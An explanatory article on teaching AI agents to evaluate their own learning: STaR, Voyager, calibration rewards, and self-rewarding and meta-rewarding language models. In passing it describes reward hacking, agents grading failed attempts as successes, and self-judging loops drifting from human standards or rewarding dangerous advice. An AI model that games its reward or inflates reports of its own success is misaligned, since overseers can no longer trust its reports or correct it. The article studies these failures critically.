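# Bootstrapping self-evaluation and metacognition in AI agents from human supervision

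## The proposal to teach agents self-evaluation and then hand it over

A self-improving agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and learns from its own experience to do them better, with little new help from people. Most such agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose, computer code or commands for other software. Some agents improve by retraining the model on their own successful work, while others leave the model unchanged and build up a store of notes or programs, but both kinds need a way to decide what counts as success.

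Suppose an agent maintains a company's software. It repairs display errors reliably, fails about half the time when it moves data between databases, and has never managed to speed up a slow search. It has one night of computing time in which to improve. Practising display repairs would waste the night, and the slow search may be out of reach for now. Database moves look promising, and the agent could work on them by retraining on its past successes, writing notes about its failures, inventing exercises for itself, or asking an engineer questions. In the morning it has to check whether it has improved, which is hard because a higher score on exercises it wrote itself may only mean that the exercises were easy.

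### Metacognition and its three parts

Metacognition is the psychological term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking or learning. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, describes it as a loop in which people assess how well they are doing and use the assessment to choose what to do next. The loop can fail at the assessment step. Weak students often overestimate themselves and prepare too little, while underconfident ones may put their effort in the wrong place. The survey finds no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and some researchers use the word for any model that rereads and revises its answer. It also finds mixed evidence on how far models have the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the evidence for monitoring and the evidence for control are not equally strong, and that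 a model may carry information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. The software agent, for example, could have a fairly accurate internal signal that its database work is shaky and still continue without changing anything.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, apply the idea specifically to learning. They argue that an agent cannot keep improving unless it can evaluate, reflect on and adapt how it learns, and they divide this ability into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is the agent's assessment of its own capabilities, its tasks, and the learning strategies (ways of acquiring an ability) available to it. Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn and how. Metacognitive evaluation is reviewing a period of learning in order to learn better next time.

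For the software agent, knowledge includes its estimate that it fails half its database migrations, and planning is the decision to spend the night practicing them with invented exercises. A test the next morning would show whether it has improved. In evaluation, the agent also judges whether the exercises caused any improvement, and whether notes or an hour with an engineer would have worked as well with less effort. It then uses the answer to update its knowledge of its strategies.

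### Fixed loops and choices of the agent's own

People usually make all these decisions for the agent. Liu and van der Schaar call it extrinsic metacognition when a fixed, human-designed procedure steers the agent's learning, and intrinsic metacognition when the agent steers its own learning.

Their example of a fixed procedure is STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to reason in writing before it answered, without paying people to write thousands of examples. They started with GPT-J, a model that is small by present standards, ten worked examples, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions with an answer key from CommonsenseQA. Each round runs as follows.

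1. The model writes a line of reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps only the reasoning that ended in a correct one.
3. For each question the model missed, the program reveals the correct answer and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Successful attempts join the collection without the hint, as if the model had found them unaided.
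4. The program fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the collection. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected set of examples.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 36.6% with the worked examples alone to 72.5%. A fine-tuned model about thirty times larger scored 73.0%, and GPT-J reached only 60.0% when Zelikman and colleagues trained it to give answers directly. The model wrote nearly all of its own training material but made none of the metacognitive decisions. People chose the questions, success was defined by the answer key, and the order of steps was fixed.

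Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why loops of this kind stop working. A loop that people designed for one domain may fail in another. The loop also stays fixed while the agent changes, so a procedure that suited a weak learner can hold back a strong one.

STaR's record offers some support for both. Its filter rests on the assumption that a correct answer is a sign of sound reasoning. That nearly always holds in addition problems, because one slip makes the answer wrong. But a random guess among five options is right one time in five, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions would let through a great deal of poor reasoning. Without hints, the loop also learns only from questions that the model already answers correctly, so improvement ends once the model stops solving new ones. People noticed this problem and devised the hints, which raised the final score from 68.8%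 to 72.5%. STaR does not show whether an agent in charge of its own learning would have noticed the problem.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the decisions, which task to try next, to an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The game has no set goal; players gather materials and craft better and better tools. The language model GPT-4 proposes each task. In its prompt, people set the overall aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and caution it against tasks that are too hard for now. The prompt also lists the agent's possessions, surroundings, and past successes and failures. GPT-4 then writes a small program to carry out the task, the game runs the program, and GPT-4 receives any error messages. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests a correction. Programs that pass go into a library of skills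 for later use. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves to a different task.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 distinct items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison. When they replaced the tasks GPT-4 proposed with random ones, the number of items fell by 93%. A handwritten task list also did worse than GPT-4's choices, partly because it ignored the agent's current situation. Removing the self-check cut the number of items by 73%. Voyager's results therefore depended on the agent's judgement of which tasks to attempt and whether it had succeeded, but both judgements were fallible. GPT-4 sometimes proposed a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, and the self-check could fail to accept spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

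Voyager has only one way of learning, however. It writes a program, runs it, checks the result and stores what passes. It never compares this method with another, and it cannot find out whether six attempts would work better than four. Liu and van der Schaar concluded in 2025 that existing agents relied mostly on fixed mechanisms like these. That has begun to change. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite the code that controls how they improve.

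### From human labels to the agent's own judgement

To make these decisions, the agent has to learn the necessary judgement. Liu and van der Schaar propose to start it off with human supervision, in three steps.

People first train the agent's judgement of tasks and strategies with labels or carefully selected signals. For the software agent, engineers might create these seed labels by going through a few hundred past jobs and marking which were within its reach, which were worth practising, and which method of practice suited each. The agent then tries different strategies and compares the outcomes, so that it no longer depends wholly on the engineers' opinion of what works. It may find, for example, that notes help with database moves but not with slow searches. Finally, the agent keeps refining these skills as it improves itself, and the handover takes place as its own judgements replace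 the human labels as the training signal.

The proposal is attractive because a modest number of early human judgements might be enough to start a process that then sustains itself. People cannot label every task that an agent will meet over years of learning, and their labels may no longer be right once the agent becomes more capable than they are.

The difficulty lies in the second and third steps. To compare the outcomes of two strategies, the agent needs a measure of success. If there is an external measure, such as whether a program passes its tests, the comparison can correct the agent's early mistakes. If the agent has to judge success itself, a mistake in its judgement may also distort the evidence it would use to detect that mistake, and its standard may drift away from the one people intended. Much therefore depends on which external checks remain after the handover.

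Liu and van der Schaar describe three ways for people and agents to share control. Under shared responsibility, both take part in the metacognitive work. Voyager did this on a small scale: its version of GPT-4 could not see, so people acted as the critic when the agent built a house. Under hierarchical guidance, people steer at a high level and the agent settles the details, much as Voyager's designers set the aim of discovery and left the individual tasks to GPT-4. A gradual handoff starts with people in charge and transfers decisions to the agent as it becomes able to make them. The seed-label scheme most resembles a gradual handoff, but it could be combined with either of the other arrangements. For example, engineers could hand over the choice of exercises but permanently keep control over which parts of the company's software the agent may touch.

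Liu and van der Schaar published their proposal at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 as a position paper, an article that argues for a direction of research. They sketch the seed-and-handover scheme but do not test it. Experiments would have to show how many labels it needs, when the handover should happen, and whether the agent's judgement would get better or worse afterwards. Later work has mostly taken up their diagnosis of the problem. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes a way to measure metacognition in agents, counts theirs among the papers establishing that metacognition matters and is often missing. Evidence on the scheme itself has to come from systems that other researchers built, often for other purposes, and that contain parts of it.

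### How a judgement becomes a training signal

Those systems share a set of techniques, most of which come from work on making chatbots helpful. Lambert (2025) gives a textbook account of them in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The raw material is usually the preference pair: two answers to the same request, with a record of which one a person preferred. People find it easier to compare two answers than to give either a mark out of a hundred. A reward model turns many such comparisons into a score for any single answer. It is a language model, adapted so that its output is a number, and its training rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

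$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 thus predict that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and equal scores predict an even split. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, points out that preferences shift with context and framing, change during the labelling itself, and have many dimensions, and that the reward model loses some of this detail by reducing it to one number.

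In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the model may learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

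In either method, a language model can act as the judge and supply the preferences or scores in place of a person. Its prompt contains the request, one or two answers and some criteria, and it returns a score or picks the better answer. This costs little and works on almost any subject, but the verdict isn't guaranteed to be right. A verifier only checks whether a solution is correct. It may be a program that runs tests or, as in STaR, compares the solution with an answer key, or it may be another model, which can err like any judge.

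### Why a model can learn from its own verdicts

It may seem odd that a model could learn anything by marking its own work. Whatever it knows when it marks, it presumably knew when it wrote. The usual reply is that checking is often easier than producing: many people who could not write a good melody can tell one from a bad one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the idea measurable. Their generation-verification gap is the improvement in the average quality of a model's answers that comes from using a verifier's scores to select among them:

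$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers and $g$ is the model that checks them. They may be the same model. $J$ is the average true quality, $\hat{u}_g$ is the scores $g$ gives, and $w$ is the rule that turns scores into a selection, for example "keep everything above 8 out of 10".

Suppose that a model writes ten answers to a problem, and four are correct. It then marks them, passing three correct answers and two wrong ones. Accuracy is 40% among all ten answers and 60% among the five that passed, a gap of 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on those five can teach the model to write such answers at the first attempt. If the model had instead passed two correct answers and three wrong ones, accuracy among them would still be 40%, so the gap would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from them. Song and colleagues also define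 a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 20 points out of a possible 60, or one third. The relative gap matters for strong models, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point and its remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

The verifier doesn't have to read the answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler version of the gap, in which a verifier picks one of several answers and the gap is positive if the pick is right more often than a single try. A majority vote produced a positive gap on three of the paper's test sets.

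The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Song and colleagues measured it on several families of models, drawing 128 answers to each question. On trivia questions, the largest version of the model Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly, and selecting answers by its own verdicts added less than one point. This makes sense because a model that never learned a fact has no easier way to check it. A finished sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models gained anything on small sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles and selection added 17 points, while the smaller versions gained practically nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a given model to check. When models did assign marks, they most often gave ten out of ten.

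When Song and colleagues held the verifier constant and strengthened the model that wrote the answers, the gap narrowed, because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. This gives Liu and van der Schaar's case against fixed loops a measurable form, since a fixed judge becomes less useful as the agent improves. Another result is a problem for their remedy. Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of writing, marking and fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, retraining the judge along with the writer in every round, and the gap still shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds, in small and large models alike. The answers also grew less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognise answers that were correct but rare. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the findings still bear on the handover. An agent that takes over its own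 evaluation would seem to need either judgement that improves faster than its work or information from outside.

Descriptions of self-improving systems tend to focus on what the agent does alone, which makes the human contribution easy to overlook. STaR needed only ten worked examples, but it also needed an answer key to 9,741 questions, which it used in every round. To assess any system as evidence for the proposal, we need to know what people supplied, what the agent learned from it, which judgements the agent took over, and what stayed fixed throughout.

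## Teaching a model to predict what it can do

Before the software agent can plan its night of practice, it has to estimate how likely it is to succeed at each kind of job. The seed labels could be the engineers' opinions, but researchers usually get them by grading the model's answers to questions against a key that people prepared, so nobody has to guess what the model can do.

These estimates can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if the agent succeeds as often as they imply, for example by completing about 70% of the jobs to which it gives a 70% chance. They discriminate if the jobs that succeed get higher estimates than the jobs that fail. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. One reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to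 trust. The other reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, so its average confidence is too high, but its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An agent that chooses among tasks needs discrimination most, because it can't use identical estimates to choose between them.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of similar estimates. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

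### Predicting success before the attempt

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two kinds of estimate on a series of Anthropic models. The first, P(True), is the probability that a given answer is true. The model answers a question, then reads the question and its answer again in a prompt that asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is the estimate. This takes no extra training, but the estimates were poorly calibrated unless the prompt contained worked examples. They also improved when the prompt showed several other answers the model had given to the same question.

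A model can't use P(True) to choose which tasks to attempt, because it can only estimate P(True) after making an attempt. It can estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK) on trivia questions.

1. The model answers each question 30 times, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
2. A program checks the answers against the key.
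3. If 20 answers are right and 10 are wrong, the question enters the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
4. Training adjusts the model, together with a small added component that outputs a probability, to fit these labels. For this question the best fit is about 67%.

On new trivia questions, the estimates were well calibrated and distinguished well between questions the model could and couldn't answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested the largest model on other kinds of question to see how far this ability carried over, then trained a second version on four kinds at once. The table gives the AUROC of each version.

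| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of the ability carried over to new tasks, but the percentages were often wrong even where the ranking was good. The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on these tasks, and it gave uniformly low estimates for the story passages. But it had learned more than a list of easy topics. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

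### A reward for honest confidence

A model can also learn to write its confidence as part of its answer, through reinforcement learning. The standard reward for questions with a key is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A blind guess then costs nothing, and the stated confidence doesn't count at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence:

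$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The penalty is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for assessing weather forecasts. A wrong answer gets a reward of −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2. A right answer gets 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 but 0.36 at 0.2, so a model that always states low confidence loses reward on its right answers.

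Suppose that an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The average reward over the two possible outcomes is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. If the model is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.27, and stating 0.2 earns 0.20. When $q = p$, the model earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with its chance of being right, so it also gains by giving its best answer.

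Not every penalty has this second property. A reward for calibration alone would give the maximum score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, has the same weakness even when combined with a reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

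Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with the standard reward, and calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The model trained on the paragraph questions was also tested on six sets of questions unlike those in its training. On these, training with the standard reward raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21, which still leaves the model's confidence about 21 points off on average. Prompting the model trained with the standard reward to reason about uncertainty helped little, so most of the gain came from the change of reward.

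Like P(True), this confidence comes after the answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the same penalty to longer tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent tried each task six times, and at every step it stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Training scored each stated confidence against the simulation's record of whether that attempt succeeded.

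Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this was easy to achieve, because the agent usually failed and could improve its calibration just by stating lower confidence. AUROC at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions, is better evidence, and it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This improvement doesn't help with stopping failing attempts early, but it does help an agent choose what to practise, which only requires comparing tasks.

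### How well current models predict their own success

Without such training, models tend to overrate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models gave better estimates only within the Claude family.

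Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine jobs in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure, and chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down roughly half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models made reasonable decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, so the poor results came from those estimates. Sonnet's improvement came mainly from accepting fewer jobs, since it became no better at telling which ones it could do.

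Models overestimate their success by a wide margin on longer work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 difficult software tasks. After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a success rate of 73% when the true rate was 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when the true rate was 22%. For all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better at separating successes from failures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason is that a plausible-looking repair leads the model to give too little weight to the task's difficulty. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found similar overconfidence midway through long tasks, with average confidence at 77% and actual success at 31%.

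Stronger models may overestimate themselves less. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on command-line tasks, with two much smaller models. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, while the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

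It is less clear how this ability is affected by post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the standard reward damaged calibration and their own reward repaired it, so the effect depends heavily on what the training rewards. The survey by Liu and colleagues also cites evidence that training Llama 3 to follow instructions made its confidence less informative, especially in science. That evidence comes from an early version of a study by Cacioli, who has since replaced the measure because it requires a choice between two alternatives, which open questions don't offer. Cacioli also corrected the marking after finding that the marking program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly because it couldn't recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence.

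The revised study measures how much a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words of its answer, reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. On trivia, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for the original Llama 3 and 26% for the instruction-trained version. On a second set of questions, the figures were 15% and 16%. The instruction-trained version still did much worse in science and technology, at 14% against 26%, but it did better in sport, at 35% against 27%. These figures don't support a general loss from instruction training, though one pair of models can't settle the matter.

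The differences between subjects remained after the revision. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models Cacioli tested. Gemma 2's confidence removed only 8% of the uncertainty there, compared with 28% in popular culture. Together with the uneven carry-over in the training experiments, this suggests that the ability is at least partly tied to a domain. If the software agent predicts its display repairs well, that gives little reason to trust its forecast for fixing slow searches.

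### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could predict its own success well by recognising hard questions, without knowing anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues checked this using two models with the same design but different training data, and questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average estimate of its chance of answering correctly was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. The estimates contained some information about the particular model, but the difference averaged only about six points.

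Later work is more sceptical. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict their own correctness and each other's. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reaches a negative conclusion about models' access to their own linguistic knowledge.

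Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, identified a reason such comparisons may miss real self-knowledge. Models of similar size succeed or fail together on about three quarters or more of questions, so one model's record is a good substitute for another's. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own internal activity or from another model's, then compared the classifiers only on questions where the two models' results differed. The model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This makes sense if factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored, while any competent reader can see how hard a mathematics problem is.

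For choosing tasks, the accuracy of an estimate matters more than its source, and a stronger second model might estimate just as well. But a general sense of difficulty has a serious limitation in an agent that learns. The agent's chance of completing a database migration may double after a month of practice, even though the migration is as complicated as before.

### When the predictions choose the training tasks

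An agent that uses its predictions to select its training tasks needs new labels as training changes what it can do. The 30 answers per question used to create the P(IK) labels come from the model at one stage of training, so they are out of date after the next round. The answer key remains valid, so the agent can attempt the questions again and compare its new answers with the key. The new labels come from the agent's own attempts, but they are only as accurate as the outside check that decides which attempts succeeded.

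A case from Suvarna and colleagues shows what could happen without that check. Before starting one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success. It solved the task in only 1 of 32 attempts but graded 31 of them as successes. Training its predictions on those grades would have taught it to predict a success rate of about 97% on a task where the true rate was 3%. Where no answer key or test exists, the agent needs another source of grades, such as a judge of finished work that experts have helped to train.

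Even with a reliable check, the agent gets labels only for the tasks it attempts. If it wrongly considers a kind of task hopeless, it will stop trying and never collect the evidence that would correct it. This could have happened with the story passages, which the version of P(IK) trained only on trivia uniformly rated too low. Occasionally attempting randomly chosen tasks would reveal such mistakes, though it would waste some computing time.

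The calibration reward could also distort the choice of tasks. An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, so an agent that could choose its own tasks would do best with those it already performs reliably. The software agent, for example, would keep choosing to repair displays. Damani and colleagues didn't face this problem because they chose the questions. An agent that chooses for itself needs a separate rule for what to practise, such as a preference for tasks with a middling chance of success, like the database moves at about 50%. But practice may not raise that chance, and predicting how much it will is a separate problem.

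## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a judge seeded with human rankings

When the software agent writes a guide to database moves for new engineers, it has no test or answer key for checking the guide's quality. Developers usually score such work with a reward model trained on human preferences, which stays fixed while the model being scored learns. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a fixed reward model can't improve along with the model it trains. They had a single model write answers and judge them, so that training might improve both abilities.

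"Self-Rewarding Language Models" dates from January 2024 and uses Llama 2 70B, an open model that is weak by present standards. It is still a useful early example because the switch from human to model judgments is so simple. Human rankings train the judge once, and the judge's own verdicts replace them from then on.

### Seeding the judge

The human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people wrote several answers to the same request and ranked them. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 requests and their top-ranked answers to teach the model to respond. They also needed examples of judging, which they had to create because Open Assistant has rankings but no written evaluations or scores.

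1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 3,200 answers.
2. The fine-tuned model read the human answers to other requests, wrote a short justification for each and gave it a score out of five.
3. They kept an evaluation only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.
4. They threw out some of the evaluations with the most common score, 4, so that the scores would be less lopsided.

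This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing. People wrote none of the evaluations, but their rankings were used to filter them, much as the answer key was used in STaR. The filter had a similar weakness, because a poor justification could pass if the scores happened to be in the right order.

The rubric also came from humans. An answer earns one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the request, being useful on the basics, clear and organised writing in an assistant's voice, and expert quality. Before the model had seen any judging examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs with this rubric, but only 26.6% with a different five-point rubric that described each mark as a separate category.

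### One round of self-judged training

Fine-tuning on both seed sets produces the first model in the series. Each later model comes from one round of the following loop, which involves no further human ranking.

1. Llama 2-Chat, a separate model, writes new requests. Its prompt contains eight sample requests, six of them from the human seed.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
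3. The same model scores every answer three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The best and worst answers become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the program drops the request.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the pairs produces the next model.

Suppose that one request asks for the guide to database moves, and the model scores its four answers like this:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
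|---|---|---|
| A: long, step by step | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B: sound but brief | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| C: covers backups only | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
| D: mostly off the subject | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |

The loop pairs A with D and discards B and C. Training then makes answers like A more likely relative to answers like D. Averaging the three scores reduces random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that all three share. If answer A tells engineers to delete the old database before anyone has checked the copy, and the judge misses this every time, the loop will teach the model to give dangerous advice.

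The losing answers were necessary for the model to improve. When Yuan and colleagues left them out and fine-tuned a model on the human answers plus 11,254 answers that had received a perfect score, it did no better than one trained on the human answers alone.

### What improved, and by whose measure

The answers improved on AlpacaEval 2, the usual test at the time, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 everyday requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. The first model won 9.94% of the comparisons, the second 15.38% and the third 20.44%.

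The judge's agreement with humans matters more for the handover from human supervision to self-evaluation. On the held-out human rankings, agreement was 65.1% before the model trained on the judging examples and 78.7% after. It rose to 80.4% and 81.7% in the two self-judged rounds, although the model received no further judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as the model got better at following instructions in general, it also got better at following the instruction to judge.

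Human rankings therefore account for 13.6 points of the improvement and self-training for 3.0. With a test of this size, a three-point rise could be partly luck, and one measure fell: the share of the judge's full-mark answers that people had ranked first went from 44.3% after one self-judged round to 43.2% after two. The self-judging loop ran only twice, because the first of the three trained models used only human data. Yuan and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect the effect to level off.

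The AlpacaEval gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, and they also point to the shortage of reasoning tasks in the seed data. A rubric about relevance and clarity is also poorly suited to finding a false step in a proof. The later system DeepSeekMath-V2 used a checker trained on experts' scores for that task.

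Much of the evaluation relied on other AI models, with GPT-4 grading the answers and Claude 2 helping to decide when to stop each round of training. The average answer also more than doubled in length, and AI graders tend to favour long answers. The researchers compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their results went in the same direction as GPT-4's. But agreement among AI graders is generally weak reassurance. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained against one AI judge can learn tricks that also earn high scores from other AI judges.

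### Training the judge as well

After the seed training, Yuan's loop trains the model only to answer, so any gain in judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the judge directly. The model scores each of its answers eleven times. It then takes the answer whose scores vary most and acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgements of that answer and picking the one it considers more accurate. The preferred and rejected judgements become training pairs, as good and bad answers do.

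The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on Yuan's judging examples and ran for four rounds. To keep answers from getting longer, the program chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for plain self-rewarding with the same length rule.

Agreement with human rankings followed a different pattern, shown in the table alongside results from the original experiment. The absolute levels may not be comparable between rows, because the models differ and the second paper may count ties differently, but the direction of change within each row is informative.

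| Agreement with human rankings (%) | Before judging examples | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B (Yuan and colleagues) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | – | – |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | 62.8 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | 62.8 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

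The steady rise in the first row did not recur with the smaller model. Plain self-rewarding left the judge agreeing slightly less with human rankings than it had at the start, and meta-rewarding increased agreement for one round before the gain disappeared. Over the same four rounds, the meta-rewarded judge came to agree more with GPT-4. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that human agreement faded because the judge practises on model-written answers, while the human rankings cover human-written ones. That explanation is fairly benign, but an agent that could see only its win rate would not have detected the change.

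The meta-judge also became biased towards judgements that gave higher scores, preferring them 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five, which leaves little room to tell a good answer from a better one. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and after that they trained only the answers. The added layer of self-evaluation had the same problem as the one below it, because nothing outside the model checked the meta-judge.

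### Pairs whose better answer is known in advance

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) trained a judge on pairs of answers built so that the better one is already known. A model answers a real user's request, then writes a similar but different request and a good answer to that one. For the software agent, the original request might be how to copy a database, and the altered one how to compress a database. Even a good answer about compression is a poor answer to the original request, so the first answer should win.

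The judge then compares each pair up to 15 times. The program keeps one comparison that reached the expected verdict, discards the pair if none did, and fine-tunes the judge on the comparisons it kept. A mistaken verdict can't enter the training set as it could in Yuan's loop, because the label doesn't come from the judge. However, the pairs cover a narrow range of bad answers. They train the judge to detect answers that miss the question, but are less useful for teaching it to detect answers that address the question and get it subtly wrong.

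Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and tested on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with an agreed winner. Five rounds of training on synthetic pairs raised accuracy from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model scored 85.6% after a single round of training on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-rated examples. Repeated rounds on the human labels reached 87.0%, which is a fairer comparison. A conventional reward model built from the same labels scored 88.8%. These results suggest that the synthetic pairs did about as well as human ones on this test.

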